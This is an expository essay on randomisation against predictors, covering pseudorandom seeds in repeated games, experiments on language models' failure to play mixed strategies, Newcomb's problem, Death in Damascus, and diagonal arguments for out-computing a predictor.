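An agent needs only a much shorter seed if it can compute for longer than its opponent. In Budinich and Fortnow's result, the opponent is limited to about n<sup>k</sup> steps for some fixed k. The agent uses a complexity generator, which may run for longer than the opponent can. Its seed is slightly longer than Ck log n bits, where C is a constant that depends on the generator. The opponent must hide its moves from an agent with more computing time, so it uses a cryptographic generator with a seed of n<sup>δ</sup> bits. For any fixed ε > 0 and large enough n, neither player can gain more than ε per round by deviating. The proof assumes that both kinds of generator exist.

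For illustration, let n = 1,000, k = 3 and C = 2, although the theorem guarantees nothing at any particular n. The agent's seed is a little over 60 bits, so there are about 10<sup>18</sup> possible seeds. A single run of the generator can take about 10<sup>18</sup> steps, but the opponent gets only 10<sup>9</sup> steps for the whole game, too few to complete even one run. An opponent with enough steps could run the generator on every seed, because both the number of seeds and the number of steps per run are only fixed powers of n.

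This theorem comes closest to a logical coin. With a cryptographic generator, the opponent can run the program as easily as the agent can, and fails to predict the agent only because it doesn't know the seed. With the complexity generator, the opponent knows the program but doesn't have time to run it, like a predictor that can't finish computing a long chain of hashes before its deadline.

The agent still needs its few secret bits because Budinich and Fortnow represent each player by a circuit, with a separate circuit for each n. Without a seed, the agent could play only one sequence of 1,000 moves, and some small circuit with those moves built in would predict them all, just as either "print 0" or "print 1" predicts a single unseeded bit. With 10<sup>18</sup> seeds, there are far too many sequences to build into a small circuit.

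A real opponent would have to compute the moves to know which circuit to pick. Publishing a random phrase just before the game would keep the opponent from starting early, but the theorem doesn't cover a seed that the opponent can read. A logical coin based on a fresh public phrase therefore also relies on the assumption that nobody can finish the computation in time, even if they know the input.

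### Other games and the price of a coin

Hubáček and colleagues show that players also need randomness in every other two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria are mixed. If one round needs β random bits, an exact equilibrium of n rounds needs βn. Rock-paper-scissors needs log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits, per round, so 1,000 rounds need about 1,585 bits. A player whose random bits fall short of the required number by a fixed fraction loses at least some fixed amount per round to an opponent with unlimited computing power.

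When the players' interests are not completely opposed, they may need almost no randomness. Hubáček and colleagues give an example that adds two options to matching pennies. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Heads | Tails | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −3, 6 | −3, 6 | −3, −3 |
| Heads | 6, −3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Tails | 6, −3 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |
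| Punish | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −4, −4 |

If the game lasts one round, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and each gets 0 on average. If it lasts n rounds, they can cooperate in every round but the last and toss a coin only then. A player who plays heads or tails early gets 6 instead of 3 in that round, but the other then plays Punish until the end, which limits the cheater to at most −3 per round. Even a player who cheats in the second-to-last round gains 3 and then gets −3 instead of 0 in the last, so there is no net gain. Each player therefore needs only one random bit, however many rounds the game lasts.

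More generally, a constant number of random bits is enough if each player has an equilibrium of the one-round game that gives it a higher payoff than the worst the others can force on it. The players can then follow a predictable schedule for most of the game, because they can threaten anyone who deviates with that worst payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium payoff is already the worst the opponent can force, so this threat doesn't deter deviation.

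A weakness of the example is that the punisher also loses 3 per round, so a player might not believe the threat. Hubáček and colleagues note that credible threats can also let players manage with little randomness if the one-round game has two equilibria with different payoffs for each player, but this game has only one equilibrium.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass studied games in which randomness is available, but computation, including randomising, can reduce a player's payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, a player facing an opponent who mixes evenly earns 0 on average before this reduction, whatever it plays. If randomising reduces its payoff, it does better by playing rock every time. The opponent then does better by switching to paper, so mixing evenly is no longer an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass showed that such games may have no equilibrium when randomising reduces payoffs, but always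 have one when it doesn't. A long hash chain takes a lot of computation, so an agent with a logical coin is also tempted to skip the work whenever it thinks the opponent isn't trying to predict it.

### Language models asked to play at random

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampler usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token. A model at an ordinary temperature therefore has access to randomness, but experiments show that little of it affects the model's choices.

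Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. The models nearly always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to answer "1" 45% of the time, did so in only 2 of 100 separate trials, and raising its temperature to the maximum made almost no difference. In a version of matching pennies with unequal stakes, where the best strategy is to show heads 40% of the time, the models tested could work out that strategy but didn't follow it.

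A year later, newer models had the same problem. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a form of matching pennies in which one prize varies. A player whose prize for matching on one side goes up should still choose each side half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other mix. When the prize was four times its original size, the models chose the side with the bigger prize in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. People did much the same in an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which 96% chose that side.

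With equal prizes, the models seemed to split their choices evenly, but only because Foster had varied the order of the options. In all 1,440 replies, Gemma 4 chose whichever option came first, so an opponent that knew the wording of the prompt would have won every round. In one reply with unequal prizes, the model worked out that it should flip a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and picked the side with the big prize.

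Letting the models see their earlier choices made them too regular. When Foster asked for ten 50/50 choices in a row, five of the six models switched sides between 80% and 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, while fair coin tosses would split evenly in only about 12 of 48. An opponent who knew Gemma 4's pattern could predict the tenth choice with certainty from the first nine.

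Foster also gave the models a tool that returns a random number. When the instructions stated the probabilities, the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what a perfect randomiser would show in samples of that size. In the game, the models had to decide whether to use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions with equal prizes but in only 7% with the larger ones. Even with the tool available, opponents could earn about 4% to 14% more than their equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no clear gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Frequent use of the tool did not ensure equilibrium play. With the larger prizes, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning used it in 94% of decisions, compared with 85% for Luna, but Nemotron's choices in one of the two roles stayed far from equilibrium.

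*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also separates the decision to randomise from how to do it, using a zero-sum game based on an old Chinese story about horse racing. In one series of games, a human opponent started randomising with prime numbers after several rounds, and the results then evened out. Anyone can list the primes, so this was apparently a logical coin, and it would have failed against someone who knew how the human was using them.

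A model can also use its own text as a coin. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) had models write a random-looking string first and then derive their choice from it. The models usually added up the character codes and took the remainder after dividing by some number, or applied a simple hash. If the string is "k7Q", for example, the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which sum to 243. For a fair coin, the model can choose heads if the sum is even and tails if it is odd, so here it chooses tails. For a 30% chance of heads, it can choose heads only if the last digit is 0, 1 or 2, so it again chooses tails.

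Summing the codes of many characters reduces the bias from each one. If each code is odd 60% of the time, independently of the others, the sum of three codes is odd 50.4% of the time, and the remaining bias shrinks by a factor of five with each further character. In practice, though, DeepSeek-R1 did best with strings of about 24 characters on a task with nine options. Misaki and Akiba attribute its larger errors with longer strings to arithmetic mistakes.

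They tested five models on several sets of probabilities, in ten batches of 100 trials each. When asked to answer heads 30% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 missed the target by an average of 26.2 percentage points without the method and 4.3 with it. An ordinary pseudorandom generator missed by 4.0 in samples of the same size. GPT-4o missed by 30.0 points without the method, which means it always answered tails, and by 10.8 with it.

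Misaki and Akiba also had a model play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten programs written to exploit patterns. The programs could see every earlier move, while the model could see none. With the string method, the model's average score was close to zero. It did worse when they only told it to play an equilibrium strategy, and it lost consistently when they let it choose its own strategy. The near-zero score is good evidence that the string method's moves had no easy pattern, but none of the programs could run the model to simulate its choices.

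The string is a seed that the model generates at the last moment, and its usefulness depends on how hard it is to guess. Misaki and Akiba examined 1,000 strings from the model QwQ-32B and found that 947 began with the digit 7. In 50 cases the model used only the first character to choose between heads and tails. Of those 50 strings, 45 began with 7, and those 45 gave 43 tails and 2 heads.

Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* found even less variety in passwords that Claude Opus 4.6 generated in 50 separate conversations. Only 30 different passwords appeared, and one of them came up 18 times, although common password checkers rated a typical one at about 100 bits. The request was different from Misaki and Akiba's, so strings written for a game may vary more. But if a model used one string 36% of the time and its other strings were evenly split between heads and tails in each round, it would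 play one side 68% of the time in that round. An opponent could find that side by running the same model repeatedly, and would then win 0.36 per round on average.

At temperature zero the sampler adds no randomness. Misaki and Akiba had another model, s1.1-32B, write 100 strings in a row at that setting, and found that the strings were harder to compress when the model reasoned for longer. These strings amount to a logical coin. Resistance to compression doesn't make them secret, because an opponent that runs the same model on the same prompt gets the same strings, apart from any small numerical differences between machines. The opponent needs about as much computation as the player did.

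## What a coin is worth against a predictor

A player without randomness can lose every round of matching pennies, so any coin whose flips the opponent can't predict is worth having. In Newcomb's problem, an agent without a coin can collect $1,000,000 by one-boxing. A coin can add at most $500 to that, and it can cost the agent far more.

### Two-boxing one time in four

In *Cheating Omega*, the player uses two quantum coin flips to two-box with probability ¼. The payoff depends on how the predictor treats an agent that chooses by coin flip.

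Suppose the predictor can't foresee the flips and predicts whichever act is more likely. The agent one-boxes three quarters of the time, so the predictor puts the million in the closed box. The agent always gets the million and gets the extra $1,000 a quarter of the time, for an average of $1,000,250. An agent that two-boxes 49% of the time averages $1,000,490, and the average approaches $1,000,500 as the chance of two-boxing rises toward one half. If the agent two-boxes more than half the time, the predictor leaves the closed box empty.

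The two-flip plan still beats one-boxing if the predictor makes mistakes. *Cheating Omega* considers a predictor that reverses 1% of its predictions at random. Against it, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and the two-flip plan $990,250. If the predictor reverses 49.9% of its predictions, one-boxing is worth $501,000, the two-flip plan $501,250, and two-boxing outright $500,000.

Now suppose the predictor computes the coin's outcome. It fills the box exactly when the agent will one-box, so the agent gets $1,000,000 three quarters of the time and $1,000 otherwise. The average is $750,250, which is $249,750 less than the agent would get by always one-boxing.

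A predictor can reduce the agent's average winnings just as much without foreseeing the coin, by filling the box with probability ¾. Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, uses such a predictor to argue that flipping a coin doesn't avoid Newcomb's problem. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, the agent expects p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is highest at p = 1. The average is the same as for a foreseen coin because the agent's winnings are the sum of the amounts from the two boxes. The closed box is full three quarters of the time and the agent takes the open one a quarter of the time, whether or not these events are correlated. The risk is different, though, because when the predictor and agent draw separately, the agent one-boxes and finds nothing 3 times in 16, which never happens with a foreseen coin.

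Nozick's harsher predictor leaves the closed box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. The two-flip plan then earns the open box's $1,000 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $250, whereas two-boxing outright would earn $1,000.

| What the predictor does | Value of two-boxing with probability q | Value at q = ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| Can't foresee the coin and bets on the likelier act | $1,000,000 + $1,000q, for q below ½ | $1,000,250 |
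| Foresees the coin | $1,000,000 − $999,000q | $750,250 |
| Fills the box with probability 1 − q | $1,000,000 − $999,000q | $750,250 |
| Leaves the box empty for randomisers | $1,000q | $250 |

Causal decision theory doesn't recommend using the coin against any of these predictors. Once the prediction has been made, an agent gets $1,000 less whenever its coin lands on one-boxing. The $1,000,250 goes to an agent that was already set to follow its coin when the predictor made its prediction.

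### How sure the agent has to be

An agent with a logical coin doesn't know whether the predictor has computed it. Let s be the agent's probability that the predictor can't. If the coin says to one-box, the agent gets the million either way, just as it would have without a coin. The coin makes a difference only when it says to two-box. The agent then gains $1,000 if the predictor failed to compute the coin, and loses $999,000 if it succeeded. The coin is therefore worth using only if

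s × $1,000 > (1 − s) × $999,000,

which means that s must be above 0.999.

The mixing probability q doesn't appear in this condition. Two-boxing less often makes the gain and the loss rarer in the same proportion, so it can't make a doubtful coin worthwhile. An agent that is 99% sure of its coin loses $2,250 on average by following the two-flip plan.

The threshold depends on the prizes. If the open box holds a fraction x of what the closed box may hold, the agent's confidence must exceed 1 − x. With $100,000 in the open box, the threshold is 90%.

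With the usual prizes, an agent that relies on the 28-hour hash chain must be 99.9% sure that the predictor can't finish it within the hour. After the surprises with MIT's time-capsule puzzle, such confidence is hard to justify. Even a perfect coin would earn the agent less than $500.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced philosophers to a plainly hostile predictor. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city in advance by predicting where the man would be. The man dies if they meet and otherwise has a long life ahead of him, so the two are playing matching pennies with Death as the matcher.

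If Death predicts perfectly, any choice that Death can foresee is fatal. A fair coin that Death can't foresee gives the man a 50% chance of survival wherever Death is waiting, and a coin that Death can foresee leaves him no worse off than any other foreseeable choice. If the probability that Death can't compute the coin is s, the man survives with probability s/2, so a free coin is worth tossing at any s above zero. If the coin has a price, and survival is worth 10 on the same scale, the man should pay up to 5s. At a price of 0.1, he needs to be only 2% sure that Death can't compute the coin.

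He also needs fair odds, as in matching pennies. If he goes to Aleppo with probability ¼ and Death knows it, Death waits in Damascus, leaving him only a 25% chance of survival.

The man's own uncertainty about where he will go isn't enough to save him. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* recounts a 2015 conversation between the philosopher James Joyce and Eliezer Yudkowsky about an agent that chooses between the cities with equal probability and believes it has a 50% chance of survival. Death foresees the result, so the agent is doomed. Yudkowsky offered to sell the agent a $1 ticket that pays a net $10 if it survives. The agent values the offer at ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50, but it loses its dollar every time. Joyce replied that the seller wins only by knowing something the agent doesn't.

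An agent with a logical coin can avoid buying the ticket by separating the probability that the coin lands heads from the probability that Death has computed it. The agent may give heads a probability of one half because it hasn't computed the coin itself, and still be nearly certain that Death has.

### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed added a merchant to the story in a 2014 paper called "Dicing with Death." For a small fee, the merchant tells the traveller how a fair coin has landed, and the traveller can then go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. Death can predict whether the traveller will pay, but not how the coin lands. Ahmed offers the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, spells out the argument in three premises:

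1. Causal decision theory doesn't recommend paying for the coin.
2. Paying for the coin is the only rational choice.
3. A theory that fails to recommend the only rational choice is not the correct theory.

The first premise follows from a short calculation. Let d be the traveller's probability that Death is in Damascus, and again let survival be worth 10. On causal decision theory, going to Aleppo is worth 10d, staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − d), and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. The two cities' values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which beats the coin however small the fee. On evidential decision theory, each city is worth close to zero, because choosing a city is strong evidence that Death is there, so the traveller should pay almost any fee below 5 for the coin.

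Lu accepts the first premise and attacks the other two. One reply is that the traveller already has the equivalent of a coin. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more likely Death is to be there, and the better Damascus looks. He can settle only when he leans equally towards both cities, and then something other than his reasons has to break the tie. Harper wrote that such an agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device." If Death can't foresee how the tie breaks, the traveller already has an even chance of escaping and shouldn't pay the merchant.

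So it matters which of the two chance events Death can foresee. Wolfgang Schwarz's reply, also called *Dicing with death*, works through the combinations. The table gives the average result for a causal decision theorist who stays undecided until the tie breaks, and for an evidential decision theorist.

| What Death can foresee | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − fee |
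| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument works only if Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. Lu doubts that this combination makes sense. Lu argues that even if Death simulated the traveller's thinking perfectly, the simulation would reach the even split and could go no further.

That is wrong about a deterministic program, though it may be right about some people. The program breaks ties with a step in its own code, so a simulator can predict the result. A program that can buy a physical coin from the merchant is therefore in the position Ahmed describes. If the merchant sells it a logical coin instead, a simulator with enough time can predict both the coin and the tie-break, so the fee is wasted.

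Schwarz also denies that causal decision theory recommends staying undecided when Death foresees the tie-break. An undecided traveller would then be certain to die, so every definite option looks better than indecision. But a traveller who is sure he will buy the coin sees that going straight to Aleppo gives him the same 50% chance of survival without the fee. No state of mind is stable, and Schwarz suggests that the theory may have no recommendation. He makes the evidential advice look less obvious by asking whether it would be rational to toss the coin if one had to give up both arms to do so.

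Lu's last argument compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that picks a side at random at the moment of the kick and leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements, so the gadget defeats him and causal decision theory recommends using it. In the second, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu says the gadget would scar the kicker without helping him in this case, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper.

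But the second goalkeeper also saves 99% of shots. If he can't foresee the gadget's choice, kickers who use it score about half the time, while other kickers score 1% of the time. Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will do badly against Death and blames their situation, much as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. Someone who rejects that defence of two-boxing has no new reason here to accept it.

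### Boxes for sale

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem misses the chance of a larger prize but never loses money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where a causal decision theorist pays to play a game that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both agree that the seller's prediction is 75% accurate, and the buyer has no coin whose outcome the seller can't predict.

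Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average. The buyer loses an average of $0.25 by buying and nothing by walking away.

Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends buying. The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one of the boxes is full. The buyer's probabilities that each box is full must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be ½ or more. The buyer values that box at $1.50 or more and expects a profit of at least $0.50 from buying it.

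Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer now treats Tuesday's choice as an event to predict, expects to lose $0.25 on average, and pays the $0.20. The buyer would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. Joyce's reply to the ticket seller doesn't help here, because the seller needn't know more than the buyer. An outside predictor can fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed.

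The seller also needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by changing the $3 to any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 51% accuracy, she earns an average of about a cent per sale by offering $2.02. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost, so a seller could probably predict many human buyers well enough.

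If the seller cannot foresee how a coin will land, tossing it reverses the result. Suppose the seller expects a purchase and fills one box. A buyer who picks a box by tossing a fair coin finds the $3 half the time and makes $0.50 on average. But a causal decision theorist has no particular reason to toss the coin. At the moment of choice, a toss is never worth more than the better box, so the buyer is willing to toss only if the boxes look equally good. Even then, it may break the tie alphabetically, which the seller can foresee.

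Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to someone who knows they are going to make it. Tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor does not foresee passes this test. Taking a particular box fails because the other box is then more likely to be full. Walking away also fails because both boxes are then likely to be full.

The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts a coin toss. No option is then ratifiable, so ratifiability can't guide the buyer's choice. A causal decision theorist who expects the boxes to be empty may walk away, which avoids the loss. But if the seller can watch for a toss and remove the money when she sees one, tossing the coin causes the boxes to be empty. The buyer then refuses to toss, picks a box directly, and loses $0.25 on average as before.

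Causal decision theorists can avoid the trap without a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a buyer could consider several probability assignments and judge each option by the assignment that is worst for it. Such a buyer would buy nothing here and still two-box in Newcomb's problem. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, appeals to risk aversion in similar cases but grants that pure decision instability remains an open problem.

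If the seller can compute the buyer's logical coin, she leaves the chosen box empty and the buyer loses the whole $1. If she can't, the buyer makes $0.50 on average. When the buyer's probability that she can't compute it is s, tossing the coin beats walking away only if s × $0.50 is more than (1 − s) × $1, so s must be more than two-thirds.

### Does punishing a coin toss change the problem?

Several readers of *Cheating Omega* proposed predictors that would make randomising unprofitable. One suggested that the predictor remove a share of the million equal to the probability of two-boxing, which again lowers the two-flip plan's expected payoff to $750,250. The player answered that this changes the deal, because the predictor may only fill the box or leave it empty in advance. On this view, quantum coins exist and all-knowing predictors don't, so a decision theory for real agents should be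 able to take advantage of the coins.

The objection gets the history backwards. Nozick ruled out randomising in the first note to his 1969 paper, and he put the rule into the statement of the problem itself in a letter that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974. The player with the quantum coin changed Nozick's problem, though that doesn't make the changed problem less interesting.

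Oesterheld and Conitzer have a better reply, which is that the decision to toss a coin should be as predictable as any other, even if nobody can predict how the coin will land. A predictor can therefore react to that decision using only the powers the problem already gives it. Its reaction also doesn't single out one theory of rational choice, because the probabilities with which an agent acts are part of its behaviour, whatever reasoning led to them.

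Under Nozick's rule, if the predictor requires a one-boxing probability of exactly 1, nobody can win the million, because anyone might die before choosing. One of the readers pointed this out, and another then lowered the threshold to 99.95%. Aaronson's predictor avoids this problem because a tiny chance of two-boxing lowers the chance of a full box by only the same amount.

The objection is correct that these are different problems and that a coin's value differs between them. But in Newcomb's problem a coin adds little at best. One-boxing without a coin earns the million against a perfect predictor under all of these rules, and using a coin increases that payoff by less than 0.05% under the rule most favourable to it.

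### Can rationality require a coin?

Decision theorists have a general reason for doubting that a rational agent ever needs to randomise. If one option is worth u and another v, a mixture of them is worth something between u and v, so it can't beat the better option. The abstract of Thomas Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2021) mentions a persuasive argument that Bayesian decision theory allows randomising essentially only to break ties. The calculation assumes that u and v stay the same whatever odds the agent uses, but they may change if somebody predicts the odds.

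*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a small example, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a<sub>0</sub> pays ½ for certain. Option a<sub>1</sub> pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses a<sub>0</sub>, and 0 otherwise.

A deterministic agent that chooses a<sub>1</sub> always gets 0, because the run outputs a<sub>1</sub> too. Its best choice is a<sub>0</sub>, which pays ½. But an agent that knew everything that follows from what it knows would know that it was going to choose a<sub>0</sub>, and therefore that a<sub>1</sub> would pay 1. It would then prefer a<sub>1</sub>, which contradicts what it knew. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no such agent can follow standard Bayesian decision theory here.

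Now give the program a coin that falls independently in the run and in the agent itself. If the agent takes a<sub>1</sub> with probability p, the run chooses a<sub>0</sub> with probability 1 − p, so a<sub>1</sub> is worth 1 − p. The agent's average reward is

(1 − p) × ½ + p × (1 − p) = (1 − p)(½ + p).

| Probability p of taking a<sub>1</sub> | Value of a<sub>1</sub> | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
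| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ¼ | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ¾ | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy takes a<sub>1</sub> with probability p = ¼ and earns 0.5625, more than any fixed choice. An agent that compares single acts won't keep to this policy. At p = ¼, a<sub>1</sub> is worth 0.75 and a<sub>0</sub> only 0.5, so the agent has a reason to take a<sub>1</sub> more often. That reason disappears at p = ½, where both options are worth 0.5, and the agent earns exactly what it would have earned without a coin. Randomising until both options are worth the same, as players do in matching pennies, is therefore a mistake in this problem.

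In theories of learning, an agent's goal is often to minimise regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best single option would have earned. Regret is 0.1875 at p = ¼ and zero at p = ½, so minimising regret also means choosing the policy that earns less. Oesterheld and colleagues give a worse case, modelled on Newcomb's problem. If an agent chooses the first option with probability p, that option pays ¼ + p/2 and the second pays p/4 more. Always choosing the first option earns ¾ with a regret of ¼, while always choosing the second earns only ¼ with no regret.

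Partly for this reason, Oesterheld and colleagues don't require rational agents to randomise. Their theory describes agents that repeatedly test strategies and follow those that deliver the promised rewards. In the long run, such an agent almost always takes a<sub>0</sub> and earns ½. They admit that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice, since an adversary would need the exact state of the machine and of any video stream or hardware noise it used to predict its choice. But they object to a theory of rationality that depends on being able to randomise, because an agent might lack a source of randomness.

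That is a good reason not to demand a coin from an agent that has none, but a weaker reason to excuse an agent that has one and earns 0.5 when it could earn 0.5625. The regret example doesn't settle the matter either, because it is an objection to minimising regret, not to choosing the policy with the highest average reward. If being rational means choosing the best available policy, a rational agent must use a coin in the Simplified Adversarial Offer and must not use one in Newcomb's problem when the predictor copies the agent's odds.

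A logical coin complicates the policy because a complete run of the program computes the same coin. When the coin selects a<sub>1</sub>, the run also chooses a<sub>1</sub>, and the agent gets nothing. At p = ¼ it would earn an average of only 0.375. The agent can do better than ½ only if whoever evaluates a<sub>1</sub> may run out of time and have to draw from the agent's odds instead. Let s be the probability that this happens. The average reward is (1 − p)/2 + s × p(1 − p). If s is ½ or less, the agent should never take a<sub>1</sub>. Above that, the best value of p is ½ − 1/(4s). An agent that is 75% sure that the run won't finish in time should take a<sub>1</sub> one time in six, for an average of about 0.521. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, an agent that is unsure whether the run will compute its coin can still gain by taking a<sub>1</sub> less often.

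## Out-computing the predictor instead of tossing a coin

An agent that knows its opponent's program doesn't need a coin to escape prediction. It can run the program, see what the opponent expects, and do the opposite. In matching pennies this wins every round, while a fair coin wins only half of them on average. But the agent needs enough time to run the whole program, and the opponent may be trying to simulate the agent in the same way.

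### The diagonal argument

Suppose the agent is the mismatcher, and the matcher is a program that reads the agent's code and prints the side it expects within an hour. The agent can defeat it in three steps:

1. Read its own code, for instance by opening the file it is stored in.
2. Run the predictor on that code for an hour.
3. Show tails if the predictor prints heads, and heads otherwise.

The predictor can't be right about this agent, because the agent shows the opposite of whatever the predictor prints. A cleverer predictor with the same time limit fails too, because the argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's way of building a sequence that differs from the first sequence on a list in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on.

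The agent takes slightly more than an hour, so a predictor with two hours can run it to completion and print what it shows. The same method works on any agent that halts and has no physical coin or hidden seed. An agent with three hours can then run the two-hour predictor and do the opposite. In general, any predictor with a time limit can be defeated by some slower agent, which a still slower predictor can predict.

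Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves two results about predicting endless sequences of moves. If a program generates the sequence, a predictor can foresee every move by running that program. Conversely, for any predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong in every round. Each move in that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier moves. The program that generates the sequence is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor. A predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long.

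The argument also applies to a predictor that gives odds instead of naming a side, because the agent can show whichever side the predictor gives the lower probability. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), the agent computes the predictor's probability only to within 1/8, since a program can't always determine whether a computed number is exactly ½. The predictor then never gives the agent's actual move a probability above 5/8.

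The agent wins less against a predictor that also tosses a coin to choose its side. If the agent can't foresee the result of the toss, it can profit only from the coin's bias, and it breaks even against a fair coin.

### A person set on avoiding prediction

The philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar argument about people. He called someone "contrapredictive" if they care more about proving a predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), he argued that no amount of knowledge would let a psychologist predict what such a person will do.

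The proof assumes that the person is rational, knows everything the predictor knows about them, and has time to work out what follows from it before choosing. If that information implied that the person would turn left, they would work this out and turn right, so the information would have implied something false. True information therefore implies no prediction. A pollster can keep a forecast secret if publishing it would change the vote, but the predictor can't hide a prediction from someone who can reproduce the calculation.

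Scriven also calculated how much this strategy gains over randomising. If there are n options and surprising the predictor is worth u, a random choice fails to surprise the predictor one time in n, so always avoiding the predicted option gains u/n on average. Matching pennies has two options, and surprising the predictor turns a payoff of −1 into +1, so n and u are both 2 and the average gain is 1 per round.

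With two options, the person can defeat only one predictor at a time, because a bystander who expects the opposite of whatever that predictor says will be right. According to Scriven, someone with n options can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson point out a hidden assumption in Scriven's proof. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had time to finish its calculation, and the person (the "avoider") can be sure of causing that failure only by finishing a copy of the same calculation. But the predictor has to take account of the avoider's calculation, and the avoider has to reproduce the predictor's, so the time each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time at once, an assumption Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

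| | Avoider finishes | Avoider runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor finishes | Impossible | Predictor is right |
| Predictor runs out of time and guesses | Avoider does the opposite of the guess | Both are guessing |

The top left cell is impossible because a completed prediction would be correct, but the avoider would also have made it false. Lewis and Richardson compare the premise to the claim that some arms levels would satisfy two rival countries at once. No such levels exist if each country insists on having more weapons than the other.

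They think the premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It can mean that for any given avoider, some predictor could do enough calculation, and for any given predictor, some avoider could. It can also mean that a predictor and an avoider could both do enough against each other, which doesn't follow from the first meaning.

Scriven could try to get around the premise by giving the avoider unlimited time. But then the predictor could have unlimited time too. If either stopped, the other could eventually finish, so neither would ever stop. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

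Their reply refutes the claim that some person is unpredictable to everyone. But they accept the weaker claim that for any given predictor there is some possible avoider, which is enough for an agent that faces one particular predictor with a known deadline.

Recent philosophers have discussed a version called the paradox of predictability, in which the predictor has to reveal its prediction. Jenann Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) considers an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle. The intelligence must tell a device what the device will do, and the device does something else. The device could be a lamp wired to turn on when a display shows "off" and to turn off when it shows "on."

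In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Izolda Takács uses the paradox to argue against scientific determinism. Alexandros Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the paradox implies nothing about determinism or about whether deterministic systems are predictable. Syrakos seems to be right about the lamp. Someone watching silently can predict the lamp by reading the display. The display can't show a true prediction, because the lamp does the opposite of whatever it shows.

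The lamp needs no computing power because it is given the prediction. In matching pennies, the opponent hides its choice until both pennies are down, so the agent has to compute that choice.

### Doing the opposite or tossing a coin

The table compares the two methods in matching pennies, against a predictor that has no coin of its own.

| What the agent does | Average result per round | What it needs |
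|---|---|---|
| Computes the prediction and does the opposite | +1 | The predictor's program and inputs, and time to run it |
| Follows a fair coin that the predictor can't foresee | 0 | A coin whose outcome is out of the predictor's reach |
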